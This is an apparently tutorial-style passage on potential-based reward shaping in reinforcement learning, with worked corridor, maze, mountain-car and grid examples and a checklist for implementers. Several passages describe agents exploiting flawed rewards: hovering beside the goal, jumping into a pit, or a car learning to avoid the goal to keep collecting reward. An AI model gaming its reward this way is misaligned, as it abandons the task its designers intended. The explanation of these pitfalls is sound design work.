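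With a terminal potential of zero, the last shaping reward is −Φ(s), where s is the state before the ending. This can make the total reward for entering the goal negative, but finishing can still be better than waiting. With Φ = 10 − d, a robot that enters the goal from cell 1 gets a shaping reward of −9 and a task reward of 1, for a total of −8. If it stays in cell 1 forever, it gets −0.9 per step, which adds up to −9 after discounting. Finishing is better by 1, which equals the task reward.

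With Φ = −d, falling into the pit behind cell 10 brings an immediate shaping reward of 10, while moving closer to the goal brings only 1.9. Walking to the goal is still the better choice, because over the whole episode it also earns 10 in shaping, plus 0.387 for the task. A robot that has not yet learned this may jump into the pit, and Khabibullaev and Dandekar measured more deaths in lava early in training. A designer who wants to punish falls can add a penalty to the task reward.

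Adding one step after the end of the episode also gives the right total. The agent enters the goal or trap, which keeps its usual potential, and then moves to an extra state with a potential of zero. Devlin recommends this and credits the idea to Ng and colleagues. The extra step adds a reward of −Φ(s_N), which cancels the leftover term. The learner has to treat this step as part of the episode, or the correction has no effect.

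Grześ shows that giving all goals the same potential is harmless if γ is 1 and every episode ends in one of the goals, since shaping then adds the same constant to every policy's return. With discounting, a positive potential at the goals adds more to the return the sooner the episode ends. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the starting state has a potential of 0. A goal one step away has a task reward of 0.5, a goal five steps away has a task reward of 1, and both have a potential of 4. The far goal has the higher task return, 0.656 against 0.5, but the near goal has the higher shaped return, 4.1 against 3.018.

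Published methods do not always follow the rule. In *Robust Reward Machine Learning and Execution in Noisy Environments* (Parac, Nodari and colleagues, 2026), the agent's tasks have several stages, such as fetching coffee and then taking it to an office. A reward machine, a small diagram of the stages, tracks the agent's progress, and the potential rises as fewer stages remain. In a worked example with γ = 0.9, the completed stage has a potential of 4 and the failed stage has a potential of minus infinity, which a program would replace with a large negative number.

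Taken literally, these potentials add 3.6 to the task reward of 1 for finishing. Both values push the agent in the direction the designer wants, so they may do no harm in many tasks. But suppose the failed stage has a potential of −1,000 and the last step has a 1% chance of failure. The expected penalty for failing is 9, more than the reward of 4.6 for finishing, so the agent does better by never attempting the last step.

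### Time limits

Programs often stop an episode after a fixed number of steps T, wherever the agent happens to be. If they leave the potential of that last state as it is, a residue of γᵀΦ(s_T) remains. Its size depends on the discount factor and the time limit:

| Discount factor γ | γᵀ after 50 steps | γᵀ after 324 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.005 | practically 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.61 | 0.04 |
| 0.999 | 0.95 | 0.72 |

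Suppose the corridor robot has γ = 0.99, a limit of 50 steps and the potential Φ = 10 − d, with the potential at the goal correctly set to 0. Walking from the far wall to the goal gives a return of 0.914. Walking to cell 1 and waiting there until time runs out gives γ⁵⁰ × 9 = 0.605 × 9 = 5.45. The best policy is therefore to hover next to the goal, as it was with the level reward.

A negative potential makes the residue a penalty for not finishing. This discourages hovering but can make jumping into a pit more rewarding than walking towards the goal. Suppose Φ = −d, the pit is behind cell 10, and the robot is at the far wall with only five steps left. It cannot reach the goal in time, so the task reward will be 0 whatever it does. Walking to cell 5 returns 5.2, because the robot gets 10 in shaping reward less a residue of 4.8, while jumping into the pit returns 10.

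The right fix depends on whether the task really ends at the time limit. If it does, as in a timed contest, the last state is terminal for that episode and its potential must be zero. Grześ points out that the same state can keep its usual potential in episodes that pass through it. The robot's observations must also include the time left, since the best action may depend on it.

Often, though, the limit exists only so that a lost robot can start again during training. The learner should then act as if the episode had continued and add its estimate of the last state's value to the return, which is called bootstrapping. Under shaping, the correct value of the last state is V(s_T) − Φ(s_T), so the estimate already contains the term that cancels the residue. The program should not also set the last state's potential to zero, because that would subtract the same potential twice.

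Khabibullaev and Dandekar kept the usual potential at their limit of 324 steps. Even without bootstrapping, the residue would be at most about 4% of the largest potential, so the difference between two policies' returns could change by at most about 8% of it. That is small enough to ignore in many tasks, but with γ = 0.999 and the same limit, the residue could reach 72%.

### Potentials that change

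So far, each state has had a single, fixed potential. If the robot is chasing a moving target, the same place can be close to the target at one moment and far from it at the next. Devlin and Kudenko prove that the guarantee survives if the program uses each state's potential at the time the agent visited it:

F = γΦ(s', t') − Φ(s, t)

Here t is when the agent arrived in s, and t' is when it arrived in s'. In practice, the program stores the potential it calculated on arrival and subtracts that number on the next step, rather than recalculating the old state's potential.

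The difference matters for a robot that has to catch a toy train on a circular track of 12 cells. Both move one cell per step, and the robot starts two cells behind. It can never catch the train by following it, but if it turns round, it meets the train after five steps. The task reward is 1 for catching the train, γ is 0.9, and Φ is minus the shorter distance between them along the track.

Suppose the program calculates both potentials from the train's latest position. When the robot follows the train, its old cell is now three cells from the train and its new cell is two cells away, so it gets 3 − 0.9 × 2 = 1.2. It gets this reward at every step, because the program rewards it for moving closer but subtracts nothing when the train moves away. With the stored potential, the distance is two both before and after the step, so the robot gets only 2 − 0.9 × 2 = 0.2.

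| Behaviour | Return with recalculated potentials | Return with stored potentials |
|---|---|---|
| turning round and meeting the train | 2.36 | 2.66 |
| following the train for ever | 12 | 2 |

If the state includes the train's position, as it should, the stored version is ordinary potential-based shaping with a fixed potential for each pair of positions. Devlin and Kudenko's result also covers potentials that change for reasons outside the state, such as when a program is still learning them. The proof is the same telescoping sum, which works whatever function produced the stored numbers.

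This contradicted an earlier belief that the potential had to converge before the agent could. Devlin and Kudenko tested it in a maze where the shortest route takes 41 steps. The agent lost 1 at each step and gained 100 at the goal, with no discounting. Two versions used potentials that never converged. In one, every state the agent entered got a new random potential between 0 and 50. In the other, the random potential lay between 0 and the current distance to the goal, which tended to reward moving away from it.

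In 100 repetitions of 1,000 episodes each, agents with and without the random potentials learned the 41-step route. The random potentials only slowed learning. This is a severe test of the cancellation, though a maze with one goal is less likely than one with several to reveal an error in handling episode endings.

The result also lets a designer fade out a shaping reward safely, by multiplying the potential by a factor that shrinks from one episode to the next. The potential stays fixed within each episode, so the best policy under the shaped reward is also best for the original task throughout the fading. A fading one-sided bonus does not guarantee this.

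Many modern learners keep a replay buffer, a store of past transitions from which they learn repeatedly. If the potential changes, the shaping rewards in the buffer become out of date. In *Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance*, Müller and Kudenko (2026) learn a potential from a vision language model that compares pairs of camera images and picks the one closer to the goal. After each update of the potential, their program recalculates all the shaping rewards in the buffer.

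This is safe, even though it may seem to break the rule about stored potentials. After the recalculation, all the rewards in the buffer come from a single potential, so the original theorem applies to them until the next update. The toy train is different because the program mixed the train's new position with the robot's old one. Müller and Kudenko also set the potential to zero in terminal states and keep it below 0.9 elsewhere. Since reaching the goal earns 1, the agent's total reward on entering it is always positive.

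### Limited sensing

A robot often cannot observe the quantity used to compute its shaping reward. In a laboratory, for example, a computer may measure the distance to the goal with an overhead camera, while the robot's own sensors detect only what is in front of it. The shaping rewards still telescope along every route, because they depend on the states the robot passes through and not on what it observes.

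The earlier example of the goal between two identical-looking cells shows this. Suppose the camera can tell the cells apart and the designer gives the left cell a potential of −1 and the right cell −3. The average starting potential is −2, so shaping raises the average return from 0.5 to 2.5 for a robot that always goes right, and from 0.91 to 2.91 for one that tosses a coin at each step. The coin toss is still better by 0.41, even though the robot gets different rewards for the same action in cells it cannot tell apart.

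Khabibullaev and Dandekar relied on this argument in MiniGrid. Their agent had no memory and saw only a square of 7 × 7 or 5 × 5 cells, while the program calculated the potential from the complete map. The map is needed only during training. Learning may still be harder, because the agent has to estimate V − Φ from a view that does not reveal Φ.

The designer can also base the potential on what the robot observes, such as its light reading, as Devlin suggests. Sensor noise then gives each visit a slightly different potential, but the errors cancel, as the random potentials did in the maze. With a final potential of zero, only the error in the first reading remains. As with the plain difference, the program has to keep the last value when the robot loses sight of the lamp.

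If the agent is unsure which state it is in, the program can average the potentials, weighting each by how likely its state is. Parac and colleagues do this for the stages of a task. In their example, the agent starts in a stage with a potential of 3 and is then equally likely to be in a stage with a potential of 3 or one with a potential of 4. The average is 3.5, and with γ = 0.9 the shaping reward is 0.9 × 3.5 − 3 = 0.15. The average changes as the agent gathers evidence, but the rewards still telescope. When the episode ends, the potential has to be zero whatever the agent believes.

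When several agents learn in the same world, potential-based shaping preserves the Nash equilibria, which are the combinations of policies in which no agent can gain by changing only its own policy. However, Devlin found that shaping can change which equilibrium the agents reach.

### A checklist for implementers

- Use the learner's own discount factor in F, and read it from the same setting so that the two cannot drift apart. For an action that lasts k steps, use γᵏ.
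- Set Φ to zero in every terminal state, including traps and failures, and still pay the shaping reward on the last step.
- At a time limit, set Φ to zero if the task really ends there. If the learner bootstraps from the last state, leave Φ alone.
- If γ = 1, make sure that the agent cannot profit by putting off the end of the episode for ever.
- Store each potential when the agent arrives in a state and subtract the stored number on the next step. Clear it only between episodes.
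- If the potential changes and the learner uses a replay buffer, recalculate the shaping rewards in the buffer with the new potential.
- Add up the discounted shaping rewards of a few complete episodes, after any clipping. Each sum should equal −Φ(s₀), which for the corridor robot at the far wall with Φ = −d is 10. For an episode that stops at a training limit, it should equal γᵀΦ(s_T) − Φ(s₀).

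## Measurements that point the wrong way: walls, dead ends and false peaks

A shaping reward can lead the robot into a corner if the measurement it uses improves along a route that doesn't reach the goal. This can happen even when every detail of the formula is right, including the discount factor and the zero potential at the goal. Straight-line distance can mislead the robot when there is a wall in the way, and brightness can mislead it near a mirror. With potential-based shaping, the best policy is still to go to the goal, but the robot may not discover it.

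Such a trap is usually called a local optimum, which here means a behaviour that no small change improves, although a very different behaviour would do better. For example, when a robot is pressed against the wall nearest the goal, every slightly different route ends farther away, and the route that works starts in the opposite direction.

### A corridor folded in two

Imagine that the eleven-cell corridor bends back on itself like a hairpin, so that cell 10 is only two squares from the goal, with a wall between them. The cell numbers stay the same, because d counts steps along the corridor. It is the shortest-path distance, the length of the shortest route the robot can travel. The straight-line distance ignores the wall. In the plan below, each cell shows its shortest-path distance first and its straight-line distance second:

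| | Column 1 | Column 2 | Column 3 | Column 4 | Column 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Upper arm | 10 / 2.00 | 9 / 2.24 | 8 / 2.83 | 7 / 3.61 | 6 / 4.47 |
| Middle | wall | wall | wall | wall | 5 / 4.12 |
| Lower arm | 0 / 0 (goal) | 1 / 1.00 | 2 / 2.00 | 3 / 3.00 | 4 / 4.00 |

The robot now starts in cell 8. Two steps to the left take it to the dead end in cell 10, and each step reduces the straight-line distance to the goal. The route to the goal begins with two steps to the right, which raise the distance from 2.83 to 4.47. The distance does not drop below 2.83 until the robot reaches cell 2.

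With γ = 0.9 and Φ equal to minus the straight-line distance, taking the detour from cell 8 to the goal returns 0.478 in task reward and 2.828 in shaping reward. Going to the dead end at cell 10 and staying there returns the same 2.828 in shaping reward but no task reward. The detour is better by exactly the task return, as the theorem guarantees. But its first step earns −0.42 in shaping reward, while the first step toward the dead end earns +0.82.

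A robot that picks the action with the highest immediate shaping reward nine times in ten, and a random action otherwise, takes about 20.5 million steps on average to reach the goal. In cells 9 to 6, it moves toward the dead end 28 times for every move away from it. A robot that always moves at random takes 156 steps. If the potential uses the shortest-path distance, the first robot takes about nine steps.

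A robot that learns long-run values has a better chance. Any policy that never reaches the goal returns 2.828 from cell 8, so once the robot has accurate estimates for the upper arm, the dead end no longer looks better than the way out. The robot then searches without guidance, as it would with the task reward alone. But to get those estimates, it has to try the moves that lead away from the dead end, and a robot that explores little may rarely try them.

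### Shadows, reflections and a second lamp

Light can create the same trap in a straight corridor. The next table gives the brightness in each cell for a lamp at the goal, using the 1/d² rule, first without complications and then with three, one at a time: a post that blocks nine tenths of the light in cell 5, a shiny panel that adds 0.1 to the reading in cell 8, and a second lamp of the same power two cells behind cell 10.

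| Cell | Lamp alone | Shadow on cell 5 | Reflection in cell 8 | Second lamp |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.010 | 0.260 |
| 9 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.012 | 0.123 |
| 8 | 0.016 | 0.016 | 0.116 | 0.078 |
| 7 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.020 | 0.060 |
| 6 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.028 | 0.056 |
| 5 | 0.040 | 0.004 | 0.040 | 0.060 |
| 4 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.063 | 0.078 |
| 3 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.111 | 0.123 |
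| 2 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.250 | 0.260 |
| 1 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.008 |

The shadow is the easiest to escape. A robot that only follows rising light stops in cell 6, but a single step through the dark takes it to a brighter cell. The reflection is harder to escape, because the robot has to pass through five darker cells before it finds a brighter one. With the second lamp, a robot that starts at the far wall is already at a false peak and finds nothing brighter until cell 1.

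Taking the logarithm of the readings doesn't help, because it leaves the peaks where they are. Averaging doesn't help either, because the extra light is real. If the goal lamp flickered at a known rate, the robot could filter out the second lamp, but not the reflection, which flickers at the same rate as the goal lamp. Scent has an advantage in still air because it has to spread around the walls, so in the folded corridor it would fade with distance from the goal along the route the robot must travel, though a draught can disrupt this pattern.

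### The mountain car

In the mountain car problem, a standard test in reinforcement learning, a car starts in a valley and has to reach the top of the right-hand hill. No wall blocks the way, but the engine is too weak to climb the slope from a standstill. The car must first back up the left-hand hill, away from the goal, to gain speed on the way down. The task reward is −1 per step until the car reaches the goal.

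Harutyunyan, Brys and colleagues (2015), in *Off-Policy Reward Shaping with Ensembles*, tried three potentials on this problem, using the exact potential-based form. One increased as the car moved right, one as it climbed and one with the square of its speed. They call the position potential "flawed by design" because the car has to move away from the goal first.

Over 1,000 runs of 100 episodes, the flawed potential beat no shaping, and early in training it also beat the height potential. But its learner kept starting each episode by driving right, and it stopped improving while it still needed too many steps. The speed potential worked best. All the learners trained on data from a car that took random actions, not on their own driving, so a bad potential could not keep them from seeing what happens on the left-hand hill. If a learner chooses its own actions during training, a bad potential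 can steer it away from that hill.

*BAMDP Shaping* (2024) reports a test in which the learner did choose its own actions, using PPO, a common method that adjusts a policy in small steps toward actions that turned out better than expected. The measurement was the car's displacement from the bottom of the valley in either direction, so backing up the left-hand hill counted as progress. As a level reward, displacement got the car farther uphill early on, but the car later learned to avoid the goal and keep collecting the reward. As a potential, displacement left the best policy unchanged but didn't help learning. The paper suggests this is because a car that climbs higher soon rolls back and loses the reward it gained.

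A third reward, given whenever the car exceeded its greatest displacement so far in training, did help it reach the goal sooner. This reward resembles the bonus for a new closest approach in the corridor, except that the record carries over between episodes. Because the valley has limited width, the record eventually stops rising and the bonus disappears.

### A mouse that unlearned its maze

A misleading reward can also undo what an agent has already learned. In *Reward function and initial values*, Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2006) trained a simulated mouse to find cheese in a maze of 20 by 20 cells. With probability 0.6 the mouse moved in the direction it chose, and otherwise it slipped to a random nearby cell. It used Q-learning with γ = 0.9 and took a random action one time in ten.

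The reward depended on the distance d to the cheese, counted in horizontal and vertical steps as if there were no walls:

r = 10 × exp(−d²/(2σ²))

The constant σ sets how far the reward reaches. With σ = 3.5 it extends about ten cells from the cheese, and with σ = 2 about six. With the wider reward, the mouse learned to find the cheese, but after about 80 trials it began to take longer again. It learned faster with the narrower reward and didn't get worse.

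Matignon and colleagues blame the dead ends within the wide reward's reach. Early in training, the mouse's estimates for untried moves are too high, so it tries everything and soon wanders out of a dead end. Later, the moves that lead back out have lower estimates than the alternatives, so the mouse gets out only if it takes several random actions in a row.

The mouse received a level reward, which rewards it for as long as it stays near the cheese, so the dead end may have become the better choice. Consider a dead end three cells from the cheese in a straight line, and a ten-step detour through cells about six away from the cheese. Ignoring slips, staying in the dead end forever earns 69 with σ = 3.5, while taking the detour earns about 53, even if reaching the cheese is worth 100, the initial value of every estimate. With σ = 2, staying earns 32 and the detour about 39. A mouse that abandoned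 the cheese under the wide reward could therefore have been learning correctly from a bad reward. Potential-based shaping rules out this explanation, though the mouse could still get stuck because it explores too little.

Matignon and colleagues got their best maze results when they rewarded the mouse only for reaching the cheese. They used distance only to set slightly higher initial value estimates near the cheese. The mouse learned much faster, and dead ends caused no trouble because experience soon corrected the estimates.

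### Paired attempts

*Keeping Your Distance* (Trott, Zheng and colleagues, 2019) looks for a way to keep distance in the reward without trapping the agent. The basic reward is given at the end of the episode, with no discounting. It is 1 if the agent has reached the goal and otherwise minus the agent's final straight-line distance from the goal.

Without discounting, this reward ranks routes the same way as a change-based one, although it looks like a level reward. The changes along a route add up to the difference between the starting and final distances, and the starting distance is fixed. The results are therefore relevant to change-based rewards too, provided the program doesn't reset the potential to zero when time runs out.

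PPO with the distance reward failed in all five runs in a maze 10 units wide. The agent knew its own coordinates and the goal's but could not see the walls, and it always ended up in a corridor at the top of the maze. The same reward failed with a simulated four-legged "ant" in a U-shaped maze.

The remedy, Sibling Rivalry, runs two attempts with the same policy, start and goal. Each attempt treats the place where the other ended as an "anti-goal" to keep away from. An attempt that misses the goal gets minus its distance from the goal plus its distance from the anti-goal, or 0 if that sum is positive. In the folded corridor, if one robot ends in cell 10, the other gets the following rewards:

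| Where the other robot ends | Distance reward | Paired reward |
|---|---|---|
| cell 10 | −2.00 | −2.00 |
| cell 9 | −2.24 | −1.24 |
| cell 8 | −2.83 | −0.83 |
| cell 7 | −3.61 | −0.61 |
| cell 6 | −4.47 | −0.47 |
| cell 5 | −4.12 | 0 |
| cells 4 to 1 | −4 to −1 | 0 |
| goal | 1 | 1 |

The distance reward falls all the way to the bend, while the paired reward rises. An attempt that misses the goal can't get a reward above 0, so reaching the goal is still best. The program also ignores the attempt that ended closer to the goal, since that one is likely to be in the trap, unless it reached the goal or ended within a set distance ε of the other attempt.

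With this method, the agent solved the 10-unit maze in all five runs. It solved the maze in one of five runs with hindsight experience replay, which relabels failed attempts as successes at reaching wherever they ended, and in one of five with a bonus for surprising experiences. In the ant maze, the agent with the surprise bonus found a path in two of five runs.

The method depends on a good choice of ε. When Trott and colleagues varied it in the 10-unit maze, low values made the agent explore too much and approach the goal slowly, and high values sent it back to the top corridor. In long U-shaped mazes, only a narrow range of values worked. *Reward prediction for representation learning and reward shaping* (2021) argues that anti-goals can create further local optima, so the method is not guaranteed to find a solution.

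Trott and colleagues also found a local optimum in a task that never requires the agent to move away from its goal. The agent moved around a 13-by-13 grid of pixels, all initially off, and had to switch some on to copy a picture. The distance was the number of wrong pixels. Switching pixels at random makes more mistakes than corrections at first, so the agent soon learned to stop switching them. In a similar building task in Minecraft, which rewarded the change in distance each block produced, the agent stopped placing blocks within about 1,000 episodes.

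Novelty search, a method from evolutionary computation, has been used to breed neural networks that steer robots through mazes. It ignores distance to the goal and favours networks whose robots end up where few others have been. In a maze with deceptive dead ends, it produced a successful robot in 39 of 40 runs. Selecting the robots that finished nearest the goal succeeded in 3 of 40 runs, no better than selecting at random, which succeeded in 4. But novelty search needs a confined space. With two of the outer walls removed, robots could always find somewhere new outside the maze, and the method succeeded in only 5 of 100 runs, compared with 2 for selection by distance.

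### Measuring along the route

The more direct answer is to measure the distance the robot has to travel. *Outperforming 1000 Euclidean Layers With Hyperbolic Goal-Conditioned RL* (2026), which studies how networks learn such distances, calls it route distance. In a finite maze with a reachable goal, route distance cannot create a false minimum, because every cell except the goal has a neighbour one step closer. In the folded corridor, it restores the original potential Φ = −d, and each step of the detour earns a positive reward.

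Khabibullaev and Dandekar cite a study of fast drone flight through obstacles. At 9 metres per second, drones trained with straight-line distance never succeeded, while those trained with shortest-path distance succeeded 43.75% of the time. Khabibullaev and Dandekar's own trial compares the same two distances in MiniGrid.

This approach requires a map, but only during training. *Good Actions Succeed, Bad Actions Generalize* (2025) trains an indoor navigation agent with the Habitat reward. Without the reward's distance term, the agent failed completely.

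A robot that learns in an unfamiliar building has to make its own map. *ScanDreamer* (Gao, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a simulated drone that maps its surroundings with a forward-facing depth camera. As it flies, the program marks obstacles on a grid and calculates the shortest route to the goal, with a penalty for passing close to walls. The program treats unexplored space as open, so its first estimate can be as wrong as the straight-line distance.

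When the drone discovers a wall, its estimated distance jumps, and the program penalizes the drone for the increase. The program calculates the change from the stored estimate, as it would with a moving target. A robot in cell 10 of the folded corridor that did not know about the wall would start with an estimate of 2. It would lose 8 on discovering the whole wall, then gain 1 on each of the ten steps to the goal. The total is 2, the same as its original estimate, so a trip into a dead end and out again earns no net reward.

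In 1,560 test flights through new layouts, the drone reached its goal 96.3% of the time. An earlier system with a straight-line progress reward reached it 59.6% of the time after the same amount of training. The new drone's controller also used the map to steer, and a further penalty discouraged it from flying where its camera wasn't pointing, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the distance measure.

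In the mountain car problem, two cars at the same position can need very different numbers of steps to reach the goal if one of them is moving fast. The equivalent of shortest-path distance is therefore the smallest number of steps to the goal from a given position and velocity. A designer who could calculate that number for every state would already have solved the problem.

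## Whether a neutral bonus speeds up learning

Policy invariance is about the policy a robot ends up with after enough training. How soon the robot learns that policy depends on the potential, the learning method and, less obviously, the initial values in its table.

### A bonus as a set of starting values

For Q-learning with a table, adding a potential-based bonus has exactly the same effect as starting the table with different values. Wiewiora (2003) proved this in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent* by comparing two learners. One gets the task reward plus the bonus, and its table entries all start at zero. The other gets only the task reward, but its entries for each state s start at Φ(s).

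Suppose also that at some point in training the second robot's entries are still higher than the first robot's by exactly Φ(s), and that both robots now make the same move. The first robot corrects its entry by

α[R + γΦ(s') − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s', a') − Q(s, a)]

The second robot has Q + Φ in its table where the first has Q, so it corrects its entry by

α[R + γ max (Q(s', a') + Φ(s')) − Q(s, a) − Φ(s)]

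Φ(s') is the same for every action a', so it can come out of the maximum, and the two corrections are equal. The tables therefore still differ by Φ(s) after the move. Since they differ by Φ(s) at the start, by induction they do so throughout training.

The two robots also behave alike, because most learners choose an action by comparing the entries for the current state, and Φ(s) raises all of those entries equally. Learners that choose this way include those that always take the action with the highest entry, those that do so except for an occasional random action (ε-greedy), and those that use the exponential rule.

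For example, if Φ = (10 − d)/10, the potential is 0 at the far wall and 0.9 in cell 1. With γ = 0.9, the first robot gets a shaping reward of 0.09 for stepping from cell 10 to cell 9. The second robot gets no reward for this step, but its entries for cell 9 start at 0.1, which is discounted to 0.09 one step earlier. With α = 1, both robots raise their entry for the step by 0.09.

So Sutton and Barto's advice to put hints into the initial estimates is equivalent to potential-based shaping, at least when the values are stored in a table. The same is true of the method that worked best for the mouse in the maze, which started with slightly higher estimates near the cheese. Wiewiora recommends setting the starting values directly when the states are few enough to list. But if the potential changes during training, no single set of starting values has the same effect.

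### The same potential with a different zero

Starting values and their corresponding potentials can be badly wrong. The robot in the next table takes the action with the highest entry in its value table and breaks ties at random. Its entries start at zero, its learning rate is 1, and γ is 0.9.

| Potential | Equivalent starting values, cell 10 to cell 1 | Result |
|---|---|---|
| none | 0 in every cell | reaches the goal after 165 steps on average |
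| −d | −10 to −1 | reaches the goal in 1 of 59,049 attempts |
| (10 − d)/10 | 0 to 0.9 | reaches the goal after about 26 steps, then walks straight to it |
| 10 − d | 0 to 9 | reaches the goal after about 26 steps, then turns back from it in the next episode |

All three potentials leave the best policy unchanged and rise steadily towards the goal. But with Φ = −d, the robot gets a positive reward even for standing still. If it tries standing still first, the entry for that action rises above zero while the untried entries stay at zero, so the robot never moves again. A first step away starts a loop in the same way. To reach the goal, the robot has to pick the right move first in all ten cells, with a one-in-three chance in each.

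With Φ = 10 − d, the robot gets 1 − 9 = −8 for entering the goal from cell 1. When it next visits that cell, every other move has a higher table entry, so it enters the goal again only after it has lowered those entries below −8.

The first robot's starting values are too pessimistic about moves it has not tried, and the second's are too optimistic. Wiewiora warns that starting values below the true ones can make the time to the first success grow exponentially with the number of states and actions. If the starting values are optimistic and moves never fail, this time grows only polynomially. Optimism is therefore safer, though it still slows learning. A robot that takes some random actions will eventually recover from either mistake.

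Müller and Kudenko (2025), in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, turn this into a rule. Suppose every entry starts at the same value Q₀. The first correction to an entry is α[R + F + γQ₀ − Q₀], so the entry rises if

R + F > (1 − γ)Q₀

and falls if R + F is smaller. A designer wants the first correction to be positive for steps towards the goal and negative for steps away from it, and standing still should not bring a positive one. With Q₀ = 0, the robot's reward for entering the corridor's goal is 1 − Φ(s), so Φ must stay below 1 in the cell before it. The reward for falling into a trap is −Φ(s), so Φ must be above 0 next to a trap. Of the three potentials, only (10 − d)/10 stays within these limits.

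Adding a constant c to the potential of every non-terminal state changes the signs without changing which states rank higher. On an ordinary step, the shaping reward becomes

γ(Φ(s') + c) − (Φ(s) + c) = F − c(1 − γ)

The terminal state keeps its potential of zero, so on the last step the shaping reward becomes 0 − (Φ(s) + c) = F − c. In an episode of n steps, the discounted changes add up to

−c(1 − γ)(1 + γ + … + γⁿ⁻²) − cγⁿ⁻¹ = −c(1 − γⁿ⁻¹) − cγⁿ⁻¹ = −c

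This total is the same for every episode, whether or not it ends. A positive c subtracts a little from the bonus on each ordinary step and a lot on the last one, while a negative c adds to the bonus in the same pattern. Multiplying the potential by a constant is less useful here, because it cannot turn a bonus for standing still into a penalty.

The amount by which the potential rises at each step also matters. On a grid of 25 by 25 cells, the shortest route between opposite corners has 48 steps, so a potential that rises evenly from 0 to 1 along it increases by 1/48 per step. With γ = 0.95, a step toward the goal earns a positive shaping reward only while Φ is below about 0.4. Above that, the discount takes away more than the step adds. Müller and Kudenko avoid this with a potential that grows exponentially, as 32 to the power of Φ. Each step closer then multiplies the potential by about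 1.075, which more than offsets the 5% discount.

### Tests of the constant shift

Müller and Kudenko tested the shift on a grid world with a time limit of 250 steps. They used Q-learning with starting values of −1, 0 and 1, and tried different shifts with each. When the only task reward was 1 at the goal, the agent learned the best route within 250,000 steps only with the shift that matched its starting value. The potential was a perfect guide to the goal in all of these runs, so whether the agent learned in time depended on the shift, a constant that has no effect on the best policy.

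Müller and Kudenko then used a task reward of −1 per step. To cancel it, the shift has to add 1 to each ordinary step, so c = −20 when γ = 0.95 and the starting value is 0. The agent therefore gets an extra 20 for ending the episode. They also set the potential to zero when time ran out, so the agent could collect this reward wherever it was. The agent learned the route very quickly in some runs, but in others it kept returning to a cell where an earlier episode had timed out and did not learn the route.

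The same choice mattered for DQN, which does Q-learning with a neural network instead of a table. In Cart Pole, the agent gets +1 for every step on which it keeps a pole upright on a simulated cart, and the potential was higher the straighter the pole stood. Shaping sped up learning when the shift lowered the reward for ordinary steps or when there was no shift. When the shift raised that reward, agents scored close to zero. This fits the formula, because with γ = 0.99, adding 1 to every ordinary step requires c = −100, which gives the agent 100 when the pole falls.

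In the mountain car problem, where every step earns −1, Müller and Kudenko used the car's speed as the potential. Only agents with no shift or a shift of +1 per step solved the task reliably, and those with +1 did best. Here the bonus for ending the episode did no visible harm. The results of both tests are averages over ten training runs.

### The ideal potential

Ng and colleagues pointed out that learning would be especially easy if the potential Φ were V, the value of each state under an optimal policy. Shaping turns V into V − Φ, so the new values would be zero everywhere. In the corridor, each step closer earns 0, including the last, where the task reward of 1 cancels the lost potential of 1. From cell 3, staying earns −0.081 and moving away earns −0.154. Each penalty equals the full long-run loss from that mistake, and the robot receives it immediately, so it no longer has to learn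 anything from delayed rewards.

The learner still has to find out which action earns 0. Müller and Kudenko gave an agent this ideal potential on a grid of 25 by 25 cells. With starting values of −1 or 1, it had not found the best route after 100,000 steps. With starting values of 0, it found the route quickly but took a long time to settle, because it could not tell a good action, which earns 0, from an untried one. A starting value just below zero solved this. (The paper prints the value as 0.01, but its explanation requires −0.01.)

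A designer who knew V would not need to train the robot. What Ng and colleagues suggested is to estimate V roughly, and their own experiments show how rough the estimate can be. The agent had to cross a square grid from one corner to the opposite one. A move succeeded with probability 0.8 and otherwise went in a random direction, each step cost 1, and there was no discounting. The random moves cancel out on average, so an attempt to move closer gains about 0.8 cells. This gives the estimate

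Φ₀ = −(horizontal distance + vertical distance)/0.8

which is −22.5 at the start of a 10-by-10 grid. They also tried half of this potential.

In a second task, the agent had to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. One potential used only the number n of flags collected so far:

Φ₀ = −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5

where t is an estimate of the number of steps for the task. If t is 40, the potential starts at −36 and rises by 8 with each flag. It does not change between flags, so it gives the agent no guidance on the way to the next one. They compared it with a more finely tuned estimate. The experiments showed faster learning with shaping, but they did not explain which potentials should speed learning up, or by how much.

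### How far ahead the learner must look

Laud and DeJong (2003) proposed in *The Influence of Reward on the Speed of Reinforcement Learning* that the reward horizon determines how fast an agent learns. The reward horizon is the number of steps a learner has to look ahead to find the right first action. A task has a reward horizon of H if the best plan for the next H steps begins with the right action in every state that an optimal policy visits. The plans' average returns must also differ enough, relative to the random variation in those returns, for the learner to tell the plans apart in a reasonable number of trials.

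With the task reward alone, the corridor has a reward horizon of 10, because no plan shorter than ten moves earns a reward from the far wall. There are 3¹⁰ = 59,049 plans of ten moves, and only one reaches the goal. With Φ = (10 − d)/10, the horizon is 1, so the robot can compare the three moves in each of the ten cells by their immediate rewards, which takes 30 trials.

In each new state, Laud and DeJong's algorithm tries all plans of length H equally often, fixes the first action of the best plan and moves on to the next state. The number of episodes it needs is exponential in H. This number grows only slightly faster than the number of states that matter for good behaviour, and does not depend on the total number of states. The proof assumes that every episode starts in the same state, that episode length and reward size are bounded, and that the learner is given H.

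The reward horizon also lets us compare potentials. In the folded corridor, a robot in cell 8 has to look 8 steps ahead with only the task reward. With the straight-line distance as the potential, it still has to look 7 steps ahead, because the route to the goal does not yield more reward than the dead end until the robot reaches cell 1. With the shortest-path distance, it has to look only one step ahead.

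A potential can also increase how far ahead an agent must look to choose the right move. With Φ = 10 − d in the straight corridor, a robot in cell 1 gets −8 for entering the goal and −0.9 for each step it stays put. The discounted penalties for staying add up to more than 8 only after 21 steps, so the robot has to look that far ahead to see that entering the goal is better. With the task reward alone, the right move was obvious from that cell.

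However, a short horizon does not guarantee that an agent will reach the goal. With Φ = −d, the horizon is 1 in every cell, yet the greedy robot almost never reached the goal. The robot could have found the right move by comparing the immediate rewards, but it stopped before it had done so. Laud and DeJong's algorithm avoids this problem because it tries every plan.

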